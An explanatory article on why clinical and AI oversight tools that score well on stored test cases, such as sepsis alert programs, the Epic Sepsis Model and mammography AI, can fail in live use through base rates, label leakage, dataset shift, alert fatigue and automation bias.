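# Why AI Oversight Tools That Pass Offline Tests Can Fail in Live Use

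## What oversight tools do and how they are tested

An oversight tool is software that checks the work of a person or an AI system and warns someone when it finds a likely error or danger. Hospitals use these tools to detect dangerous drug combinations and patients whose condition is getting worse, and AI companies use them to detect harmful or mistaken output. Developers mostly test the tools on stored cases, where the right answer is already known and nobody acts on the warnings. In real use, the warning, or flag, goes to a busy person who may not read it, believe it or act on it, so a tool can pass its test and still protect nobody. Researchers have documented this gap best in medicine.

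### From score to outcome

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and more patients die when treatment is delayed. Five hospitals in Saudi Arabia use the same program to warn ward staff of possible sepsis. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), the protocol for a trial of the program, describes how it works. The program's steps are easy to follow because it applies a simple rule and uses no machine learning.

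The electronic record receives each patient's vital signs every four hours and a rating of consciousness every twelve. The program uses these to compute a score, adding one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing (22 or more breaths a minute) and reduced consciousness. When a patient reaches two points within twelve hours, a flag appears in the nurse's worklist with a request to notify the medical team. The ward's charge nurse gets a notification with sound on a mobile device, and the doctor sees a pop-up on opening the patient's file.

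From here on the result depends on people. The pop-up asks the doctor to assess the patient and record whether the condition fits sepsis. "Yes" switches the alert off for 24 hours and "no" for 12. If the doctor instead chooses "remind me later" or "I am not from the primary team", the pop-up comes back each time a doctor opens the file. The medical team still decides on treatment. The trial's outcome is death in hospital within 90 days.

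The process runs from input to score, threshold, flag, the user's attention, the user's decision and the outcome, and any step can fail even when the earlier ones work. If a patient's breathing quickens just after a reading, nearly four hours may pass before the score changes. A doctor who does not open the patient's file sees no pop-up. If the doctor mistakenly answers "no", the program stops alerting for half a day. Even a correct "yes" changes little if the patient has been on antibiotics since the morning.

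Other hospitals differ in how staff receive and act on alerts. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* describes an alert for children that notifies the assigned nurse, who informs the physician, so the physician relies on the nurse to notice it. The model in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* recalculates its score every 15 minutes and triggers an alert at 10 or more, but the hospital does not require staff to act on the alert.

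An offline test of the Saudi program would compute the score for each old patient record and count how often a score of two or more coincided with sepsis. This would test the input, the score and the threshold. It would include nurses and doctors only through the records they had already made, and its flags could not change what happened to the patients.

Oversight of an AI system's work follows the same chain. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. Radiologists use its output to make a diagnosis, other software flags possible misdiagnoses, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. They define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a correct flag is effective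 only if someone acts on it.

### How accuracy is measured

Most offline results come as a handful of standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the tool catches. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Both start from the truth about a case and give the chance of a flag. The user is in the opposite position, with a flag on the screen and the truth unknown, and needs the positive predictive value: the share of flags that point to a real problem. This last figure depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that really contain the problem, which medical writers call prevalence. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formula:

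positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top line is the share of all cases that receive a correct flag, and the bottom line is the share that receive any flag. Take a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and run it on 10,000 cases:

| Base rate | Real problems flagged | Real problems missed | False flags | Positive predictive value |
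|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 990 | about 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 999 | about 0.9% |

The tool is the same in every row. At a base rate of 50%, nine in ten flags are correct, but at 1% the user sees eleven false flags for every correct one. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even a tool that caught all 100 real problems in the 1% row would have a positive predictive value of only about 9%. The developers would have to raise specificity from 90% to about 99.1% for half the flags to be correct at that base rate.

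The same arithmetic applies to Covid tests. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite a calculation by Germany's public health institute for a rapid test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. With 5 infected people in 10,000, 2% of positive results would be correct; with 1,000 in 10,000, about 82% would be. People often mistake a test's sensitivity for its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. Psychologists call this the inverse fallacy. For example, a buyer might see "90% sensitivity" in a brochure and wrongly expect nine in ten flags to be real.

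A predictive value measured correctly offline may not hold where the tool will run. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, discuss software that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common. Only an echocardiogram, a much more expensive scan, can confirm the diagnosis, so developers can test the software only on patients who have had both. Doctors presumably ordered the second scan because they suspected something, so the disease is probably more common in that group than among everyone who has an electrocardiogram. A larger share of the software's flags would then be false in the wider group. Sensitivity and specificity tend to change less between populations, and textbooks treat them as fixed properties of a test, though Monaghan and colleagues note that in practice they too can shift with the population.

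Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. If the Saudi hospitals lowered theirs from two points to one, sensitivity would rise because the program would catch more sepsis, and specificity would fall because it would raise more false flags. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, by weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false flag, and not by picking whichever value maximises some statistic. Their example is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine needless operations for each needed one. Clinicians from several countries put the acceptable threshold anywhere from 5% (nineteen needless operations for each needed one)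 to 40% (three for every two). Two hospitals could therefore agree on the accuracy of the same model but disagree about which patients it should flag.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, so researchers often report a measure that does not. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a tool scores a random problem case above a random problem-free one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Some researchers call the AUC misleading when the problem is rare, since a tool can have a high AUC and a very low positive predictive value. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, because the AUC measures how well a model ranks cases and, in their view, the mistake is using it to measure anything else. They do accept that it has considerable limits. Dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although even a woman at extreme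 risk would then fall below the threshold for surgery. They write that no value of the AUC marks a model as useful, and that good statistical performance alone cannot justify using a model in practice.

### Three questions about a tool

All of these measures assess the tool's accuracy. Two separate questions are whether the human-tool team, meaning the user and the tool together, does better than the user alone, and whether outcomes improve. People discussing oversight tools often conflate these three questions and treat a good answer to one as an answer to the others.

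Radiology has long had a scheme that separates a tool's accuracy from its effects on users and patients. Fryback and Thornbury published it in 1991, and Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, use an adapted version to sort research on commercial AI products. The lowest level covers basic technical feasibility, and the next covers the accuracy of the software by itself. The level after that covers radiologists' performance with and without the software, and further levels cover changes in treatment, effects on patients' health and survival, and costs to society. According to *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, success at each level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it.

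A tool's accuracy does not determine how well the team using it will do. Suppose the nurses on a ward spot 80 of every 100 sepsis cases by themselves, and a tool flags 70 of the 100. If all 70 are among the 80 that the nurses spot, the tool adds nothing. If the 70 include the 20 that the nurses miss, the team could catch every case. The tool's sensitivity is 70% either way, and testing it alone doesn't show which cases the nurses would have caught. "Necessary" in the radiologists' scheme therefore cannot mean that a tool must match its users' sensitivity, because a less sensitive tool may still help them a great deal. The example does make the strong assumptions that the nurses keep looking as carefully as before and act on every flag.

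A team that catches more cases may still not improve outcomes. The extra cases may be mild and would have cleared up anyway, or doctors may already have been about to start the same treatment. False alarms can also cause harm, and Arabi and colleagues list overtreatment among the possible effects of sepsis screening.

They also describe how outcomes can appear to improve without improving. Imagine that a hospital recognises 100 sepsis cases a year and 20 of those patients die. After it installs an alert, staff recognise another 100 cases a year, all mild, in patients who would have recovered anyway. The death rate among recognised cases falls from 20% to 10%, although the alert has saved no one. A before-and-after comparison can make this look like a benefit. The Saudi trial avoids this problem by counting deaths from any cause among patients on the wards, whether or not anyone diagnosed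 sepsis.

### Offline, silent and live testing

Evaluators can test a tool in three settings. In an offline evaluation, they run it on stored or prepared cases, where its output cannot affect what happens. An offline evaluation is retrospective when the cases are past records. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, they run the tool on live cases as they arrive but hide its output from the people doing the work. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) places this step between building a model and evaluating it in care, and cites the widely adopted Epic Sepsis Model as a warning against premature deployment. In a live evaluation, users see the flags during real work and can act on them. The Saudi trial uses the silent and live settings at the same time, with the alert running "masked" (unseen in the background) on some wards and shown to staff on others.

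These settings do not correspond one-to-one with the three questions. A silent trial tests accuracy on incoming cases and can reveal technical faults such as incompatible data, but *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that it cannot directly establish whether a tool reduces workload. Researchers can study the human-tool team offline by having radiologists read stored scans with and without the software. This is informative, but the radiologists know they are in a test and no patient is waiting, so they may behave differently on an ordinary shift.

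Outcomes are the hardest to measure without live use. Joshi and colleagues explain that a tool can help a patient only by changing what somebody does, so measuring its benefit requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. As a partial substitute, they recommend off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared if staff had acted differently. The estimate depends on assumptions that may not hold, and Joshi and colleagues treat the method as preparation for a trial.

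### Why medicine has the richest record

Medicine had much of what it needed to answer all three questions before AI arrived. Doctors were used to randomised trials and to hard outcomes such as death within 90 days. A hospital's electronic record can also hold in one place the patient's vital signs, the time of the flag, the doctor's response and whether the patient survived. All the data in the Saudi trial come from such records.

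Regulators also press for clinical evidence. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including software that marks suspicious areas on scans. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* covers the software's performance by itself and its clinical performance under separate headings. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives recommendations on clinical testing to support applications to sell such devices. The European Union also requires clinical evidence, but Antonissen and colleagues note that this evidence is not public, so published papers are often the only accessible source.

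There are many such papers, but they cover some questions much more than others. Antonissen and colleagues collected 639 papers on 173 radiology products. Of the 421 added in their latest update, only about a quarter went beyond feasibility and the software's own accuracy to look at radiologists' performance, treatment, patients or costs. In *Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Settings*, Fihn, Saria and colleagues (2022) similarly contrasted the large literature on building and validating prediction models with the scant data on their successful use in care. Medicine has more evidence than other fields, but the least of it concerns whether patients end up better off.

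## How test conditions differ from live use

A tool can be less accurate in a hospital than it was in testing, even before any user has seen a flag. The hospital's patients may be sicker than those in the test, or its cameras may be worse. The developers may have defined the problem differently than the hospital does, or let the tool use information that enters the record only after a doctor has acted. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model based on accuracy figures with several of these faults, and researchers have since worked out much of what went wrong.

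### The Michigan validation

More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. Epic's first sepsis model is a logistic regression, a formula that weights items in a patient's record and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic's documents and its studies with other health systems reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

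*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked those figures on 38,455 past hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. At the hospital's threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), catching 843 of the sepsis cases and missing 1,709. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12% at that threshold. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

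The researchers also compared the model with the hospital's ordinary care. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. An earlier warning might have helped the other 183, who make up 7% of all the sepsis cases. Epic cited them in the model's defence, as people whom staff might otherwise have missed. Healthcare Innovation adds that 60% of the patients the model missed also got timely antibiotics, which leaves nearly 700 who were neither flagged by the model nor treated in time by staff. On these figures, the model flagged about a fifth of the patients who most needed a warning, and a doctor would have had to pick them out from almost 6,800 other flagged hospitalisations.

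The researchers compared stored scores with patients' records. They didn't observe how doctors or nurses responded to flags, but inferred a risk of alert fatigue from the number of flags. Their results exposed a failure of the original validation, because the model ranked Michigan's patients much less accurately than Epic's figures had led hospitals to expect. Michigan's result was not unusual. According to TechTarget, researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, reviewed 22 outside validations of Epic's prediction tools and found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model.

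### What counted as sepsis

The disagreement was partly about what counted as sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised was unlikely to count as a case, so the model was barely penalised for missing the very patients a warning system should find. The Michigan researchers instead looked for signs of infection and organ damage in patients' records, using definitions close to those of the federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it starts.

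Epic's reply was similar. A spokesperson quoted in the Becker's Hospital Review article *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* pointed out that sepsis has no universally accepted definition, and that the current international definition, Sepsis-3, did not exist when Epic developed its first model.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the choice of definition can affect results. They ran a later version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts and evaluated it against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), 0.94 under the definition American hospitals use for quality reporting (2,366 cases), and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance (3,881 cases). The patients and the model's predictions were the same each time. A difference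 of that size could account for a good part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, though nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to that gap.

Epic also objected to the threshold, arguing that a score of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, while attending doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold with fewer false flags. This is a fair point about the positive predictive value, but a higher threshold would have pushed sensitivity below 33%, and the choice of threshold can't explain the AUC, which doesn't depend on it. Michigan's threshold was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

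### Scores that follow the doctors

An offline test can also give a tool credit for what clinicians already know. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and may also start antibiotics. These orders go into the electronic record, and Epic's first model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor had begun treating the patient. In a stored record this looks like a successful prediction, since the patient did turn out to have sepsis, but on the ward the flag would reach a doctor who was already treating it.

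Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage and devised a way to measure it. They took 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, used each patient's highest score up to a cut-off, and moved the cut-off earlier:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
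| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the first row suggests a good tool. The second row uses the usual test of whether a model predicts sepsis, and its result is close to the 0.63 from the earlier Michigan study. Even this test includes many late scores, because in 85% of the sepsis cases doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. When the researchers removed those scores too, the model did no better than guessing. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's inputs probably reflect clinicians' suspicion that a patient has sepsis.

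Leakage explains only part of the fall. The record also holds less information early in a stay. A typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no data on doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that its predictions depended on doctors' behaviour. The strictest cut-off may also slightly understate the model's usefulness, because doctors sometimes order a lactate test without strongly suspecting sepsis, and a warning soon afterwards could still help.

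Similar evidence comes from two county emergency departments in Texas, where *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the original model's median warning time was zero minutes. Epic responded to the Michigan work by citing hospitals that had used the model in care and published good results for patients, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. But a hospital's outcomes could improve for other reasons even if the model's early scores were uninformative.

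### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version uses a more flexible model (a large set of decision trees) and predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, and each health system can retrain it on local records. In 2025, Currey and Tarabichi tested it in the emergency department of a hospital that serves many poorer patients. Dutta and colleagues report that it reached an AUC of 0.90 there, compared with 0.77 for the original.

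The largest evaluation so far is by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. When they counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the range fell slightly to 0.80 to 0.90. Correct flags typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of those orders, depending on the site. Staff could see the flags during the study, and the flags may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that define a Sepsis-3 case, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

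Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by hiding the scores from staff. They also found little or no loss of accuracy when they excluded scores generated after the first blood culture or antibiotic order. But under Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Their measure of precision rose, so the mix of patients had probably also changed. The revised model seems to have much less leakage than the original, though perhaps still some.

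Most of the Epic sepsis model's flags are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong, Currey and colleagues found positive predictive values from 13% to 26%. The score needed to reach that sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that used another's threshold could get far more or far fewer flags than it expected. The evaluation also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a hospital there could wrongly assume that the 60% sensitivity applies to all its sepsis patients when it applies only to the other 70%.

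How researchers count flags can also change the result. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same model twice on 31,951 hospitalisations in Massachusetts. They first gave each patient a single score, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false flags for each correct one. This method ignores false flags from earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. The result also looks better because patients without sepsis often went home within hours, which left little time for a false flag.

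They then checked, for each hour of a stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false flags for each correct one. They also simulated muting the model for eight hours after each flag, a common way to reduce excess flags. The AUC then fell to 0.53, because an early false flag could mute a later correct one. Other teams found smaller drops. Dutta and colleagues still had an AUC of 0.84 when they judged each score by the following eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues used a version without local retraining and averaged separate results for each hour of the stay, and both choices probably lowered their AUC. Still, a doctor on the ward sees flags one at a time, which is closer to their hour-by-hour method than to their first one.

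### Different patients and different equipment

Even a tool with a sound target and no leakage can lose accuracy when the cases change, which statisticians call dataset shift. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals. The original model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Patients with cancer or multiple illnesses often have abnormal readings for reasons other than sepsis, which makes sepsis harder to detect.

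Conditions can also shift within one hospital. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The formula hadn't changed, but it was now being applied to many patients with a new infection that resembled sepsis. The university paused its alerts that April after nurses complained that there were too many.

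Researchers often deliberately include a higher proportion of positive cases in a test set than they would find on the ward, because a random sample would contain too few to measure sensitivity. This enrichment inflates the positive predictive value, for the base-rate reasons already described. It can also raise sensitivity and specificity if the researchers choose clear cases of disease and obviously healthy people, and leave out the doubtful cases in between.

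Easy cases can raise a score even without deliberate selection. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, about two-thirds of the encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A ward doctor sees only admitted patients, so the lower figure is the relevant one there.

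Google's eye-screening tool ran into trouble in Thailand because of equipment and working conditions. The tool looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, and it had matched specialists in tests on stored photographs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the tool. The nurses photographed patients' eyes and uploaded the images, and the tool was supposed to return a reading while the patient waited. Previously, a distant specialist read the photographs, which could take weeks.

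The tool rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to read. Its developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong answers. Pupils need darkness to open wide enough for a good photograph, but only two of the clinics had a room that staff could darken. Slow internet connections held up the queue, and at one clinic a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100. The study's rules also required nurses to refer anyone with an unreadable image to a specialist. For some patients that meant a long journey for an eye that might be healthy, and some nurses discouraged people from taking part.

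A sensitivity figure based on readable photographs would not reflect these failures. Suppose a tool catches 90% of disease in the images it accepts but rejects 21% of images, and disease is equally common in both groups. It then detects only about 71% of all cases by itself, and finding disease in patients whose images were rejected depends on whether they travel to a specialist. The tool's readings were accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) later reported a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95% for sight-threatening disease in a test on more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai sites. The clinics mainly had difficulty taking usable photographs and getting patients to a doctor.

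### People also behave differently in a test

In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) tested whether nine experienced radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) the same way in a study as they did at work. Each radiologist read a set that included some mammograms they had read in the clinic months or years earlier. The researchers then compared the radiologists' decisions in the study and in the clinic about whether to call women back for further tests.

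On average, the radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory study, and they differed less from one another. In the laboratory, their decisions had no consequences for patients, and they knew that the test set contained an unusual number of cancers. Either condition might explain the difference, but the experiment could not show which mattered. If the finding holds generally, a tool that beats radiologists in a laboratory may be beating a weaker performance than they would give in the clinic.

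People may miss more problems in live use because problems are rarer there than in tests. In breast screening, only a few women in every thousand have cancer, but in a test set it may be half. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to demand stronger evidence before they report a find.

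In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested the effect of rarity on radiologists in a breast-screening practice rather than on laboratory volunteers. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload, where cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of them with cancer, they missed 12%. This is the most direct evidence that rarity affects experts, but the settings also differed, since the first reading was part of routine work and the second was an experiment.

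An earlier experiment found no such effect. Gur and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, kept the setting constant and varied how often chest X-rays showed a given abnormality, from 2% to 28%, and the readers' AUC did not change significantly. Both results can be right if rarity makes radiologists more reluctant to call a scan abnormal. They would then miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, but their AUC would stay the same because it measures how well they rank scans. The lowest rate in the chest study was also higher than the rates in cancer screening.

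The size of the effect among experts is therefore uncertain, but it could matter a great deal when testing how well people and a tool work together. If a tool flagged half of the cancers that radiologists miss, and they accepted all its correct flags, the miss rates that Evans and colleagues found imply that radiologists would catch 6 more of every 100 cancers in a test where half the cases are positive, and 15 more in the clinic. An enriched test would then undervalue the tool, as long as radiologists still believed its flags when nearly all of them were false.

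## When warnings are ignored and when their absence is trusted

Users sometimes dismiss correct flags. When the tool misses a problem, they can also miss it because they saw no flag, even if they would have found it without the tool. This second failure is harder to notice.

### Fatigue, bias and complacency

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore flags after seeing many useless ones. Automation bias means giving a tool's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, and complacency means checking less carefully because a tool is also checking. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, automation bias first appeared in aviation research. Parasuraman and Manzey, in a 2010 review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed both automation bias and complacency to how people divide their limited attention.

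Researchers can distinguish alert fatigue, automation bias and complacency by observing different things. To look for alert fatigue, they can follow the same users over time. If the flags stay equally accurate but users act on fewer of the correct ones after a run of false ones, fatigue is the likely cause. Recording whether users opened each flag also helps, because a doctor who reads a warning and rejects it for a reason is still paying attention. To look for automation bias, researchers can record a user's answer, show the tool's output and ask again. To look for complacency, they can measure how thoroughly users check, such as how much of a scan a radiologist looks at or which test results a doctor opens. A user can be complacent for months without harm if the tool makes no mistakes in that time.

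Anyone who listens to an imperfect adviser will sometimes follow wrong advice, so doing so does not prove that a user is biased. Researchers also need to count the helpful changes of mind. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

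A high override rate, the share of flags that users dismiss, may reflect a bad tool rather than tired users. If only 1% of a tool's flags are correct, a perfect user would dismiss 99 of every 100. The share of correct flags that users dismiss is a more useful measure, but a hospital can calculate it only after finding out which flags were correct.

### What the team catches

A short formula combines the two failures. Let s be the tool's sensitivity, a the chance that the user acts on a correct flag, and u0 the chance that the user finds a problem when the tool is silent. The tool flags a share s of all real problems, and the user acts on a share a of those. The tool misses the remaining 1 − s, and the user finds a share u0 of those. Adding the two gives:

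team sensitivity = s·a + (1 − s)·u0

A developer with only offline results might use a simpler sum, s + (1 − s)·u, where u is the share of problems that the user finds without the tool. This sum assumes that the user acts on every correct flag and, when no flag appears, searches as well as they would without the tool.

Suppose that s = 0.60, a = 0.90, u = 0.71 and u0 = 0.39. Out of 100 real problems, the tool flags 60 and misses 40:

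| Situation | Flagged problems caught | Unflagged problems caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone, no tool | 43 | 28 | 71 |
| Naive sum | 60 | 28 | 88 |
| User dismisses some correct flags but searches as before | 54 | 28 | 82 |
| User acts on every correct flag but finds fewer unflagged problems | 60 | 16 | 76 |
| Both failures | 54 | 16 | 70 |

By the naive sum, the tool should raise detection from 71% to 88%. When both failures occur, the person and tool together catch about 70%, slightly less than the person alone. Dismissed flags account for 6 of the 19 percentage points lost, and the person's weaker detection of unflagged problems accounts for the other 13.

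The formula implies that the team does better than the user alone only if the gain on flagged problems, s·(a − u), is larger than the loss on unflagged ones, (1 − s)·(u − u0). Here the gain is 11.4 points and the loss is 12.8. The team would break even if the user found 42.5% of the unflagged problems instead of 39%.

The values of s and a in this example are illustrative, and those of u and u0 come from an experiment with mammograms. The example also assumes that an unaided user is equally good at finding the problems the tool flags and those it misses, but a faint tumour may be hard for both the user and the tool to find. If the user alone would find 85% of the flagged problems and 50% of the unflagged ones, the user's overall unaided detection rate is still 71%, but the naive sum falls from 88% to 80% even without any change in behaviour.

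The four quantities can also affect one another. Lowering the tool's threshold raises s, but the extra false flags may lead users to dismiss more of the correct ones, which lowers a. A more reliable tool may lower u0 by giving users less reason to check. The formula covers only real problems, so it leaves out the harm from false flags.

### When the tool misses a cancer

The figures of 71% and 39% come from an eye-tracking study that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in *Radiology* in July 2026 (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*). Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions. The researchers had selected cases on which the tool was often wrong. It missed 14 cancers and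 marked healthy tissue in 14 women without cancer. It was right about the other 26 cancers and 6 healthy women.

For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. For the 14 healthy women whose mammograms the tool wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers raised fewer false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the tool. Only two did with the tool, although it had placed three marks on the images. Those marks had low scores, between 10 and 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

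The eye-tracking data suggest some complacency. When reading cancers that the tool missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points a second, compared with 0.47 without the tool. This drop of about 6% probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because detection fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and decided it was harmless because the tool had not marked it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* gives some support for this. In one of its experiments, participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the software had marked the wrong place. Not all of the same laboratory's other experiments found this effect.

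The Nottingham study has important limits. All the readers worked without AI first and with it second. If they had become more reluctant to call women back by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms even without the tool. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports other limits that the researchers acknowledged, including the small number of healthy cases that the tool read correctly, the use of one company's software and the readers' limited experience with AI. The tool was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in ordinary screening. Readers who see so many errors may trust a tool less than they would in the clinic, so the effect on each missed cancer could be larger in real use. It could also be smaller if the selected cancers were unusually easy to overlook.

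In a larger experiment, radiologists also found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms with AI. For *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists assessed 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They found 16 cancers that they had missed without AI, but missed 39 that they had found without it. Specificity has much less room to rise in ordinary screening, because it was already 98% when radiologists first read these mammograms in the clinic.

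Other studies have been more favourable. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested a similar tool on 150 mammograms, half with cancer, and found that radiologists had a higher average AUC with the tool than without it. Gommers, one of the researchers, acknowledged in a Radiological Society of North America press release that over-reliance could lead to missed cancers, but considered the risk relatively low because AI now reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do.

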